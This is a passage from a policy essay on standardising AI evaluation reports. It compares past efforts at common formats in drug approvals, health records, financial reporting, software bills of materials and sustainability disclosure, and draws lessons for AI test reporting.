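But this is a reason not to fix the test method in law. A law could instead require developers to report the test version, the number of questions, the harness, the main settings and any human baseline they have. Those fields would have suited both versions of the virology test, and readers could have seen from them that the two scores should not be compared. Some fields will still become outdated, as temperature already has for some reasoning models, so the form would have to accept "not applicable".

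*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", since companies have already said that their models pose growing biological risks and have found people using them for cyberattacks. This is a fair objection to relying on reports alone, but a weak argument against standardising them, because a regulator with the power to block a model would need comparable evidence even more.

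A more practical danger is that several governments will each prescribe their own form. If New York, Illinois and the EU chose different names and units for the same 11 items, they would create differences that don't exist today. Companies would then pay to fill in every form, and the forms would be hard to change once agencies had built their systems around them.

New York can also correct mistakes in its reporting requirements more easily than California. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and developer, but its task doesn't include the contents of the transparency report. New York's AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, may make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could add a short list of test fields and revise them later without a new act. A report with those fields would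 still count in California, which accepts any public report that contains the required information.

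## Past cases in which parties with different needs adopted one format

By the 1990s, medicine regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan each required a different layout for drug companies' applications to sell a new medicine. AI regulators may be about to create the same problem. The medicine regulators agreed on a common layout in 2000. Hospitals and listed companies also came to use common formats for their records and accounts, though in different ways.

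All three cases ended with a common format in wide use, so they can show how people managed it but not how often such attempts succeed. Any feature the three share may be just as common among failures. The health-record case helps a little with this, because the same organisation produced a format that many developers avoided and later one that they adopted.

### Medicine applications: four shared modules and a regional one

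A drug company has to convince the regulator in each market that its medicine is safe, effective and well made. *What Is Past Is Prologue*, a 2005 law review comment by Lee, says the evidence can run to hundreds of thousands of pages. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021), Japan used to require a summary called the GAIYO, Europe required expert reports and tabulated summaries, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own guidance on format and content.

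Coghill reported in 2001 that one study found a company needed two to six months to rearrange the evidence in a US drug application into a European one. The figure came from Caroline Loew of PhRMA, the trade association for US drug developers, which was campaigning for a common format. An earlier article, The Tan Sheet's *PhRMA examining costs of converting NDAs to meet EU, Japanese requirements*, describes PhRMA surveying companies on conversion costs to help justify its request.

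The negotiations took place in the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which the three regions' regulators and drug industry associations founded in 1990. *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Berman, 2012) explains that regulators and industry had equal numbers of seats and decided by consensus. The three regions made up about 90% of the world market, so a small group could decide for most of it. Patients' groups had no seat, and makers of generic medicines were at most invited to some working groups.

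Their solution, the Common Technical Document, divides an application into five modules:

| Module | Contents | Who decides the layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms and the proposed label | Each region |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of the evidence | All regions together |
| 3 | Quality of the medicine and its ingredients | All together, with a slot for regional information |
| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | All together |
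| 5 | Reports of studies in people | All together |

The regions could agree on the other four modules without settling every difference because the first module holds the documents that depend on local law. The guideline's diagram labels that module "Not part of the CTD". Some other differences were easy to accommodate. For example, Europe and Japan print on A4 paper and the United States on letter paper, so the guideline specifies margins that work on both.

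The guideline covers how to arrange the evidence, and it states that it doesn't indicate which studies a company must do. ICH dealt with study requirements separately and mostly earlier. When the regions agreed on the format, Jane Henney, then head of the FDA, said in a speech that they had harmonised more than 45 topics (Henney (2000), in *The Common Technical Document*). Lee describes a dispute over how long companies should test a drug for toxicity in animals, in which the FDA insisted on 12 months and a British research group defended Europe's six. They settled on six months for rodents and nine for other animals. By the time the regions discussed layout, they had already agreed on much of the content.

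### From agreement to near-universal use

ICH's steering committee took up the idea of a common format for drug applications in July 1997, and Europe, Japan and the United States approved the format in November 2000. Companies could use it voluntarily from July 2001, and Biogen filed one of the first applications in the format that August, for a psoriasis drug. Coghill reported that Europe and Japan would make the format compulsory in 2003, while the FDA would only "strongly recommend" it. Loew expected the United States to require it by 2005.

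*eCTD Submission Metrics and Guidance* (Resnick, 2019) reports that the FDA began requiring the electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD) for the main types of application on 5 May 2017. In the 2018 financial year, nearly 100% of these applications used it. Under FDA guidance, the agency won't file a submission in a format it can't process, unless an exemption applies. A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States without the agency's approval.

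Most companies had adopted the electronic format before this threat. ProPharma Group's *FDA Sets A Deadline For Electronic Submission Of Drug Applications* reports that 87% of submissions related to new drugs used it by the end of 2014. But adoption wasn't entirely voluntary. Any company that also sold medicines in Europe or Japan had to learn the common layout anyway, and would have had to do extra work to keep using a different one at home.

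Companies and regulators shared the costs, which Henney called high in both money and scientific staff time. Loew acknowledged that many small biotechnology companies would see the change as a significant investment and were hesitant. The savings are harder to establish. The figure of two to six months is how long conversion used to take, not a measured saving, and Biogen's spokesperson said in 2001 that there was no way to tell how much time or money the new format would save.

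A common format also didn't make every file easy to process. In 2019 FDA staff were still reading the cover pages of about 850 submissions a day to decide where to send them, because the machine-readable fields were sometimes wrong. In one of Resnick's examples, a company had coded a routine safety report as an original application. The FDA's automatic checks showed only that a file was technically valid, so reviewers still had to check whether it was complete. A valid record in Every Eval Ever can have important gaps for the same reason.

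Lee's main criticism was that a common format would have limited value unless regulators also accepted one another's approvals, which Lee thought national politics might prevent. Regulators in the three regions do still make their own decisions, but companies evidently found the common format worth having anyway. The regulators' independence makes the case more useful as evidence about differing needs, because they can read the same four modules even when they disagree about whether a medicine should be on sale and are under quite different political pressures.

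### What happened outside the founding regions

Other countries also adopted the format, but many changed it. *Challenges for the registration of vaccines in emerging countries* (Dellepiane and Pagliusi, 2018) compared the supposedly common modules in templates from India, Jordan, Thailand and the Pan American Health Organisation with the FDA's version. Only 23% of the items had similar content, and 21% had similar numbering.

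These figures probably exaggerate the practical differences. The comparison counted an item as different if two templates had similar headings but only one specified what to put there. The templates from Jordan, Thailand and the Pan American organisation covered only vaccines and other biological products, while the original covers medicines generally. A network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries commissioned the analysis, and its members have to prepare all these dossiers.

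The template from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, shared 93% of its content with the original but none of its numbering. The regulators wanted nearly the same information in a different order, so companies had to rearrange it again. Differing needs can explain very little of this extra work.

Differing needs may explain more of the differences elsewhere, because a country that had no vote on a template has more reason to alter it. Berman points out that ICH's members were rich countries interested in new drugs, while many countries that later adopted its standards were more interested in affordable generics. Berman found no evidence that ICH had considered developing countries' interests, even though the World Health Organization attended as an observer.

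ICH has since admitted more members, growing from eight in 2015 to 18 by June 2021, according to its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). Newer members have also moved closer to its standards. Eglovitch's *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (2024) reports that regulators' implementation of a group of five guidelines, including the Common Technical Document, rose from 47% in 2019 to 73% in 2024. The Common Technical Document seems to have been one of the harder guidelines to implement, since GMP Publishing's *ICH report of 2024 implementation survey* singles it out as a source of difficulty.

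Even the founders have been slow to change the format. *How Did We Get Here?* (Loebel) dates the FDA's first work on the next electronic version to 2008. ICH approved that version in December 2015, and RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that its use was still voluntary in the United States and Europe. Under a July 2025 timetable from PMDA, Japan's medicines agency, Japan would accept only the new version from April 2026, Europe would require it for centrally approved medicines from 2027, and the United States would require it from 2029, 21 years after the FDA started work on it.

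ICH is also revising the module on quality. RAPS's *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q R2* reports that PhRMA wants regulators to adopt the revision at the same time, as far as possible. Otherwise companies will have to maintain two versions of the same dossier, which is the problem the common format was meant to solve.

### Health records: a large model and then a small core

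Users of health records have less in common than three medicine regulators do. A laboratory may need to send a single test result, while a family doctor wants a patient's history and an insurer wants billing codes. Countries also identify patients in different ways.

Many hospitals exchange data in formats written by HL7, a standards organisation founded in 1987. Version 2 allowed many local variations, so engineers often had to adjust new connections by hand. HL7 began work on version 3 in the 1990s to remove these inconsistencies. Its committees built one abstract model meant to cover all of healthcare and derived each type of message from it.

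Version 3 was more consistent than version 2 but hard to learn and expensive to implement. Hospitals with working version 2 connections had little reason to replace them, an example of the installed-base problem in network-effect theory. England's health service used version 3 messages in its national systems, and a document format based on the same model spread widely, but version 2 remained the usual way for hospital systems to exchange messages.

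In 2011 Grahame Grieve, an Australian developer, proposed a simpler approach that became FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides records into small units, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result, that programmers can request with ordinary web technology. As a rule of thumb, a field belongs in the core only if most existing systems already use it. Everything else goes into extensions, and a country or a speciality can write a profile listing the fields and extensions it expects. For example, the American profile has extensions for race and ethnicity, while English systems can put a patient's NHS number in the general field for identifiers. NIST's draft template for AI models uses profiles in much the same way.

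American record-software companies and hospitals began working together on FHIR in 2014, before any law required it, so the simpler design had some appeal. Regulation then made it hard to avoid. A 2016 law called for certified record software to let other programs retrieve data easily, and a 2020 rule named FHIR as the standard, with a deadline at the end of 2022. Software companies paid for the work and could pass the cost on to their customers. The government had strong leverage over the companies because it had spent billions of dollars encouraging doctors and hospitals to use certified software. Because FHIR had both a better design and a mandate, its history can't show how far it would have spread in the United States with only one of them.

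FHIR doesn't by itself make medical results comparable. Two laboratories can report a hormone level in the same field and unit but get different numbers from the same blood sample because they use different testing methods. A doctor needs to know the method to interpret the difference, just as readers of LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores needed to know which harness produced each one.

### Company accounts and custom tags

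XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format for company accounts that grew out of a 1998 proposal by Charles Hoffman, an American accountant. Each figure gets a machine-readable tag, such as one for total revenue, along with its currency and the period it covers. Investors want to compare companies, regulators want to find errors and fraud, and companies want to describe their own business in their own way.

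Unlike AI developers, listed companies already had detailed rules about what to report, and auditors to check their reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let companies file in XBRL voluntarily from 2005, but few did. In 2009 the SEC made the format compulsory, starting with the largest companies and reaching the rest by 2011. Companies paid to tag their accounts, and anyone could download the results for free. Full coverage came 13 years after Hoffman's proposal, but only about two years after the SEC made the format compulsory.

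The SEC's mandate gave companies the same encoding but let them create a custom tag when they found nothing suitable in the standard list. Sometimes they need one, because a mine and an airline have different kinds of assets. But staff may also create one because they overlooked the standard tag or thought their item was special. A program then has no way to match "subscription revenue" under one company's custom tag with the same item under a rival's standard tag.

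Even a low rate of custom tags can be a serious problem. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of using the standard tag for a particular item, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a program can compare the item across a whole group is 0.9ⁿ, where *n* is the number of companies:

| Companies compared | Chance that all use the standard tag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
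| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

An analyst can repair the gaps by hand, but if 500 companies each have 45 custom tags, interpreting all 22,500 would take 375 hours at a minute each. Custom tags tend to be for unusual items, so they affect basic figures such as net income less than this calculation suggests, and detailed breakdowns more.

The European Union later required listed companies to use a similar format but added a rule called anchoring. A company that creates its own tag generally has to link it to the closest standard tag with a wider meaning. If a company anchors "subscription revenue" to "revenue", a program can at least identify the item as a type of revenue. This lets companies keep the detail in their own tags, while readers lose much less than they would without anchoring.

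### What carries over to AI evaluation reports

The most useful idea from the medicine case is to put the real disagreements in a separate module. An AI report could have common modules for the model, the tests and their settings, the results, and the reasoning about risk. A regional module could hold whatever only some governments require, such as the quarterly summaries for California and New York. This looks quite feasible, because the laws in the virology example didn't contradict one another on any item.

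AI evaluation formats also have an equivalent of custom tags, such as the "additional_details" slots in Every Eval Ever. If ten projects record the same setting under ten names, the shared format will store the information but not make it comparable. An anchoring rule, which links each custom field to the closest standard one, would help. So would regularly reviewing custom fields and making the common ones standard.

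These cases also relied on earlier agreement about content, which is harder to copy. Drug regulators had agreed on many of the required studies before they agreed on a layout, and accountants had agreed on how to calculate profit. AI testers have no methods as settled for testing agents or judging catastrophic risk. It would make sense to start with ordinary benchmarks, where the main settings are easy to define, because agreement on everything would take a long time.

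Recipients of AI evaluation reports also have less power to reject what they are given than the recipients in these past cases. The FDA can refuse to consider an application, and the US government could deny certification to record software. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having this power, because signatories to the Code of Practice must report to it before release. The American states mostly require developers to publish something, and ordinary readers can't send back a vague report. A large corporate buyer could refuse to sign a contract, but only if it has another supplier.

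Drug companies also had a much stronger reason to cooperate. They already had to give the evidence to several regulators, so a common layout saved them work. Most of a dossier goes only to the regulator, so the layout didn't make it much easier for customers to compare their products. AI developers have less compulsory paperwork to simplify, and a common format for public reports would make their products easier to compare. In this respect they are more like the companies that ignored XBRL while it was voluntary. XBRL is therefore a better guide than the medicine case to public AI reports, though the medicine case is a better guide to confidential reports for regulators.

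Finally, AI developers and regulators couldn't wait 21 years for an update, but the basic structure of a report doesn't have to change as fast as the tests do. The standard list of American accounting tags is updated every year while the underlying XBRL format stays the same. An AI format could similarly keep its list of benchmarks and settings separate from the rest of the format.

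## Past cases in which rival formats persisted

Software makers, accountants and writers of sustainability reports have also tried to agree on common formats, but each group still has at least two. The software case is directly relevant to AI because both of its main formats now have fields for AI models and their test scores.

### Software ingredient lists

Most software contains components that somebody else wrote. When researchers find a flaw in a popular component, organisations want to know which of their products use it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, so a program can look up the answer.

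Two communities built formats for these lists for different reasons. Open-source developers connected with the Linux Foundation created SPDX, originally to track which licences applied to the code they reused. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, started CycloneDX in 2017. *Survey of Existing SBOM Formats and Standards* (2021), by the US government agency NTIA, found that these two formats and a third, SWID, overlapped in content but had different types of users. *SBOM Landscape Analysis* (Georgiadou, Gavrila and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, still recommends SPDX to organisations most concerned about licences and CycloneDX to those most concerned about vulnerabilities.

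Formal standardisation didn't pick a winner. SPDX became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021, and CycloneDX became a standard of another body, Ecma International.

The two formats have since grown more alike. SPDX can still record the licence of a single snippet of code, and CycloneDX can describe hardware and running services. But according to *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025), both can now express which vulnerabilities a product has and whether an attacker could exploit them. A lawyer and a security engineer could therefore use the same list and ignore the fields they don't need, so differing needs are a better explanation for why two formats arose than for why both persist.

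The formats probably also persisted because switching would take a lot of work. Each has its own community and many tools that programmers would have to rewrite. Both were already widely used by 2021, when the US government first published a list of minimum contents, so choosing one would have hurt the other's users.

Governments could have chosen one format anyway, but decided not to. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, lists 17 data fields but lets authors choose their format and tells recipients to accept any that is widely used and interoperable. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs compulsory for products with digital elements, but OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, explains that any commonly used machine-readable format will do. Germany's cybersecurity agency,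 BSI (2025), accepts both formats and sets a minimum version for each.

Under one of CISA's rules, an author should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. This rule would also suit AI evaluation reports. Every Eval Ever has no such rule.

### What conversion between the formats loses

Georgiadou and colleagues estimate how faithfully information passes from one format to the other:

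| Information | SPDX to CycloneDX | CycloneDX to SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | 100% | 100% |
| Basic details | 95% | 95% |
| Vulnerabilities | 95% | 95% |
| Dependencies between components | 90% | 90% |
| Licences | 75% | 85% |
| How the software was built | 70% | 85% |

They don't explain how they arrived at these percentages, and their field-by-field comparison uses versions older than BSI's current minimum. But it is plausible that converting a file from SPDX, which specialises in licences, loses some licence information. If a component's users must obey two licences at once and the converter keeps only one, a company that relies on the converted list could break the other without knowing. Georgiadou and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original SPDX file as well. Anchore's *Format Conversion*, the documentation for a popular SBOM tool, similarly advises users to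 keep the tool's own complete file and convert from that.

Much of the inconsistency between formats arises before anyone converts a file. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that some tools describe the same project differently depending on the format the user requests. One tool, gh-sbom, takes its data from different sources for SPDX and CycloneDX. The consistency score for Java licences in gh-sbom and another tool, ort, was 0% in SPDX and 30.77% in CycloneDX. Some tools also gave different fingerprints for the same file after supposedly using the same algorithm.

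Tools that share a format can still misread each other's output. *SBOMproof* (2025) describes vulnerability scanners that missed flaws when they read lists of software components from other tools, although all the lists were in SPDX. The researchers wrote a program that rewrites one tool's SPDX entries in the way another tool expects. Detection improved substantially, but the program couldn't restore information missing from the original list, such as the version of the operating system family, which a Microsoft tool left out.

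The cost of having two formats falls mainly on toolmakers, who have to support both, and on their customers. Georgiadou and colleagues put the price of commercial tools at typically £10,000 to £100,000 a year, but the tools do much more than convert files, so only part of that price can be due to having two formats.

### AI scores in SPDX and CycloneDX

Both formats can record an AI model's test scores, but in different amounts of detail. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives each score a type, a value, a "slice" (the part of the data it covers) and a confidence interval. In an example record from SPDX, a score is just a name and a value. LLaMA 65B's MMLU score from Stanford's harness might look like this in CycloneDX:

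```
{ "type": "MMLU accuracy", "value": "63.7%",
  "slice": "all subjects",
  "confidenceInterval": { "lowerBound": "62.9%",
                          "upperBound": "64.5%" } }
```

And like this in SPDX:

```
{ "type": "DictionaryEntry",
  "key": "MMLU accuracy", "value": "63.7%" }
```

The interval is a rough calculation from the benchmark's 14,042 test questions. A converter from CycloneDX to SPDX has to drop the interval or invent a name for each end of it, and other tools may not recognise those names. More seriously, neither entry has a field for the harness, so a reader who also saw the score of 48.8 couldn't tell why it was lower. Both formats accept custom additions, but these raise the same problem as custom tags in company accounts.

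SPDX has kept some of its original priorities. It has a compulsory core and eight optional profiles, including one for AI. The first condition that SPDX's *AI* page lists for conforming to that profile is that every AI package must have a licence conclusion.

People also disagree about what the formats cover. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SPDX and CycloneDX with its own list of 41 fields for checking a model's security. It found good overlap with SPDX on evaluation results and very little with CycloneDX 1.6, which is odd because CycloneDX's documentation includes a lot about test scores. The low overlap may be partly because most of the 41 fields cover things like file integrity. Only five are about evaluation and disclosure, and the one for test settings such as temperature has the lowest of three priorities.

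The larger problem is missing content. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined CycloneDX records that a program generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every record had all the required fields, but the program can fill these in itself with items like a serial number. The model-card category, which includes evaluation and limitations, scored only 19.5% on average. About 39% of records named a dataset, and only 211 records had a meaningful description of the model. The program may have missed information in the models' pages, but a developer who never wrote down a model's limitations would leave the same gap in SPDX.

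Governments are unlikely to fill this gap through ingredient lists for AI systems. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for such lists, again without choosing a format. The performance measures it included cover security and operations, such as resistance to manipulation and uptime. Readers would have to follow a link to the model card for most other test results.

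### Company accounts under two rule books

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes US GAAP, the accounting rules for American companies. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which well over 100 countries use. In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), the two boards pledged to make their standards "fully compatible" as soon as practicable. The Journal of Accountancy explains that people generally took this to mean that a company following US GAAP would automatically comply with IFRS too, even if the two sets of standards were worded differently.

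FASB's chairman told Congress in March 2003 that there were "literally hundreds of differences" between US and international accounting standards, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman tells US Congress about convergence progress* (2003). In 2009, G20 leaders called for convergence by 2011, according to IAS Plus' *IASB-FASB convergence*. But when the Journal of Accountancy (2013) reviewed the convergence projects, its verdicts ranged from "substantial success" to "not converged". FASB and the IASB issued a largely common standard on revenue in 2014, but American companies still use US GAAP.

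IFRS and US GAAP still differ on loan losses. Both boards agreed that banks should record expected losses before borrowers get into trouble, but they chose different periods over which to count those losses. Suppose a bank makes $100 million of loans and expects to lose $1 million in the first year and $3 million over the loans' whole life. It would normally set aside $1 million at the start under IFRS and $3 million under US GAAP. Its first reported profit before tax would therefore be $2 million lower under US GAAP for the same loans. XBRL tags can make both figures machine-readable but not comparable.

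Readers' needs probably don't explain why US GAAP and IFRS both persisted, because investors in New York and London want to know much the same things about a bank. But some companies had an interest in keeping US GAAP, because switching to IFRS could have raised their taxes. Suppose a shop buys an item for $10 and later an identical one for $14, then sells one for $20. US GAAP lets the shop assume it sold the newer item, for a profit of $6. IFRS forbids this method, and if the shop assumes it sold the older item, its profit is $10. American tax law allows the first method only for companies that also use it in their accounts, so a company that switched to IFRS could no longer use it for tax.

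Legal authority and timing seem to matter more. Kirsch's *The Evolution of the Relationship between the US Financial Accounting Standards Board* traces contact between FASB and the IASB's predecessor back to 1973, so each side had built up nearly 30 years of rules before the Norwalk Agreement. The World Accounting Report recounts that in 2002 the EU made IFRS compulsory for listed groups from 2005, while the SEC was still considering whether to allow American companies to use it. Nobody had authority over both jurisdictions. In July 2012 the SEC's staff published a paper that made no recommendation, according to FM magazine's *IFRS Foundation trustee*. Later that year FASB's chair, Leslie Seidman, said that complete comparability was not achievable in the near term.

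Mutual recognition lowered the cost to companies of having two sets of accounting standards. A European company with shares listed in New York once had to reconcile its IFRS accounts with US GAAP, showing how its profit would have differed under American rules. In their 2006 roadmap, the boards supported ending this requirement, and CFO magazine reported that it would end by 2009. The SEC dropped it in 2007 for foreign companies that used the IASB's standards in full, and the EU decided in 2008 to accept US GAAP accounts from American companies.

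But the reconciliation had been useful to investors. Without it, anyone comparing a German bank with an American one must estimate the differences themselves. Mutual recognition saved companies work but left some of that work to their readers. Similarly, if AI regulators accept one another's reports unchanged, developers could write fewer documents without making models any easier to compare.

The convergence programme helped readers to some extent. Compliance Week quotes Seidman as saying that ten years of work had significantly improved comparability. Seidman led one of the two boards and so had reason to judge the work favourably, but the common revenue standard supports the claim.

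### Sustainability reports and their readers

By 2020, companies could choose among several voluntary schemes for reporting on climate change and other sustainability issues. In November 2021, the foundation behind the IASB announced a new body, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). By August 2022, the foundation had absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Value Reporting Foundation, itself the product of a merger. In June 2023, the ISSB published two standards, IFRS S1 on general disclosures and IFRS S2 on climate.

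The schemes that merged mainly served investors. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards also serve workers, local communities and the wider public, stayed separate. So did the EU, which had proposed a reporting law seven months before the ISSB was created and now has its own European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). Unlike the split in accounting, this one reflects a real difference between readers.

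The ISSB asks for information that could affect investors' decisions. The EU follows "double materiality", which requires a company to report both how sustainability issues affect its finances and how it affects people and the environment. Suppose a paper mill legally discharges waste that ruins a fishery downstream, and the company is unlikely to be fined or lose customers. The EU's standards would require the company to report this if the harm is serious enough, but the ISSB's might not. If the mill is also likely to flood, both reports should include that risk because it matters to investors.

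In principle, an EU report should contain most of what an ISSB report does, plus the harm the company does to other people. A company could write one document and mark which items matter to investors, since the ISSB allows extra information as long as it doesn't obscure what investors need. This fits the weak form of the claim, because serving more readers makes the report longer but doesn't require anything the ISSB forbids.

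The EU's revised standards take the international ones into account, but a report that follows them doesn't automatically comply with the ISSB's standards, IFRS S1 and S2, according to the Belgian auditors' institute, IBR-IRE. Some differences between reporting rules come from measurement methods rather than readers' needs. If a company owns 40% of a power station that emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, one common method counts 40,000 tonnes, while another counts all of it or none, depending on whether the company runs the plant. When the European Commission adopted the revised standards in July 2026, it moved its rules on greenhouse gases closer to the international ones, according to WPK's *European Commission adopts delegated Acts on the simplified ESRS*. It presumably wouldn't have done so if European readers had needed the old rules.

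The same revision suggests that the EU is firmly committed to its wider readership. Companies had complained about the burden of reporting, and EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* says that the new version has fewer mandatory data points but keeps double materiality. The Commission could keep serving that readership because EU law compels companies to use its standards, whereas the ISSB depends on countries to adopt its own.

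Mapping has reduced the burden of the split, though probably not by much so far. In 2024 the ISSB's parent foundation and EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's standards, published joint guidance that matches their climate disclosures. It helps companies fill in both reports from one set of data, but they must still check that they satisfy each standard. The EU's revision has also created a temporary split. Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* explains that companies may use either the old or the new version for 2026 and must state which. The new version first becomes compulsory for 2027, according to EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*, so it is too early to measure how comparable the reports will be.

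### Six cases compared

The table compares these three cases with drug applications, health records and company accounts in XBRL, where parties with different needs did adopt a common format. Many of the entries are judgment calls.

| Case | How far needs differed | Could a recipient compel a format? | Core with extensions? | Did converters work? | Did comparability follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
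| Drug applications (Common Technical Document) | A little | Yes, and the founding regulators chose the same one | Yes | Slowly, with months of work | In layout, while decisions stayed separate |
| Health records (FHIR) | A lot | Yes, the US government did | Yes | Partly, with adjustments by hand | Partly, since laboratories' methods differ |
| Company accounts (XBRL) | Somewhat | Yes, the SEC did | Yes | Poorly for custom tags | For basic figures, less for details |
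| Software ingredient lists | A lot at first, less now | Yes, but governments accepted both | Yes, in both formats | For basic fields | Partly, as tools disagree |
| Accounting rules (US GAAP and IFRS) | A little | Yes, but each side required its own | No | Only with a costly reconciliation | More than before, but not fully |
| Sustainability reports (ISSB and EU) | A lot | The EU could, the ISSB couldn't | Partly | Partly, for climate | Too early to say |

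How much users' needs differed doesn't distinguish the first three cases from the last three. Users of health records needed very different things but adopted FHIR, while investors in American and European companies needed much the same things and still have two sets of accounting rules. Having a core with extensions doesn't distinguish the cases either, because SPDX and CycloneDX both have one.

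The factor that best fits these cases is whether those who could compel a format all required the same one. They did in the first three cases, at least in the main markets, but in the last three, governments either accepted both formats or required different ones. This explanation is a little circular, since a format that every authority requires will spread. The cases do show that the power to compel a format isn't enough to produce a single one, because the SEC and the EU both had that power and used it to keep separate accounting rules.

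Differing needs can also influence what the authorities choose. The EU kept its own sustainability standards partly because it wanted to serve more readers than the ISSB did. The table shows only that large differences in needs don't always prevent a common format and that small ones don't guarantee it, so it can't show that needs are unimportant.

The six cases are a small, non-random sample. All are large and well documented, and three were chosen because they ended in a common format and three because they didn't. With so few cases, a factor may match the outcomes by luck. If a factor is present in three of the six cases at random, the chance that those are exactly the three that ended in a common format is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three cases from six. With five unrelated factors of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.
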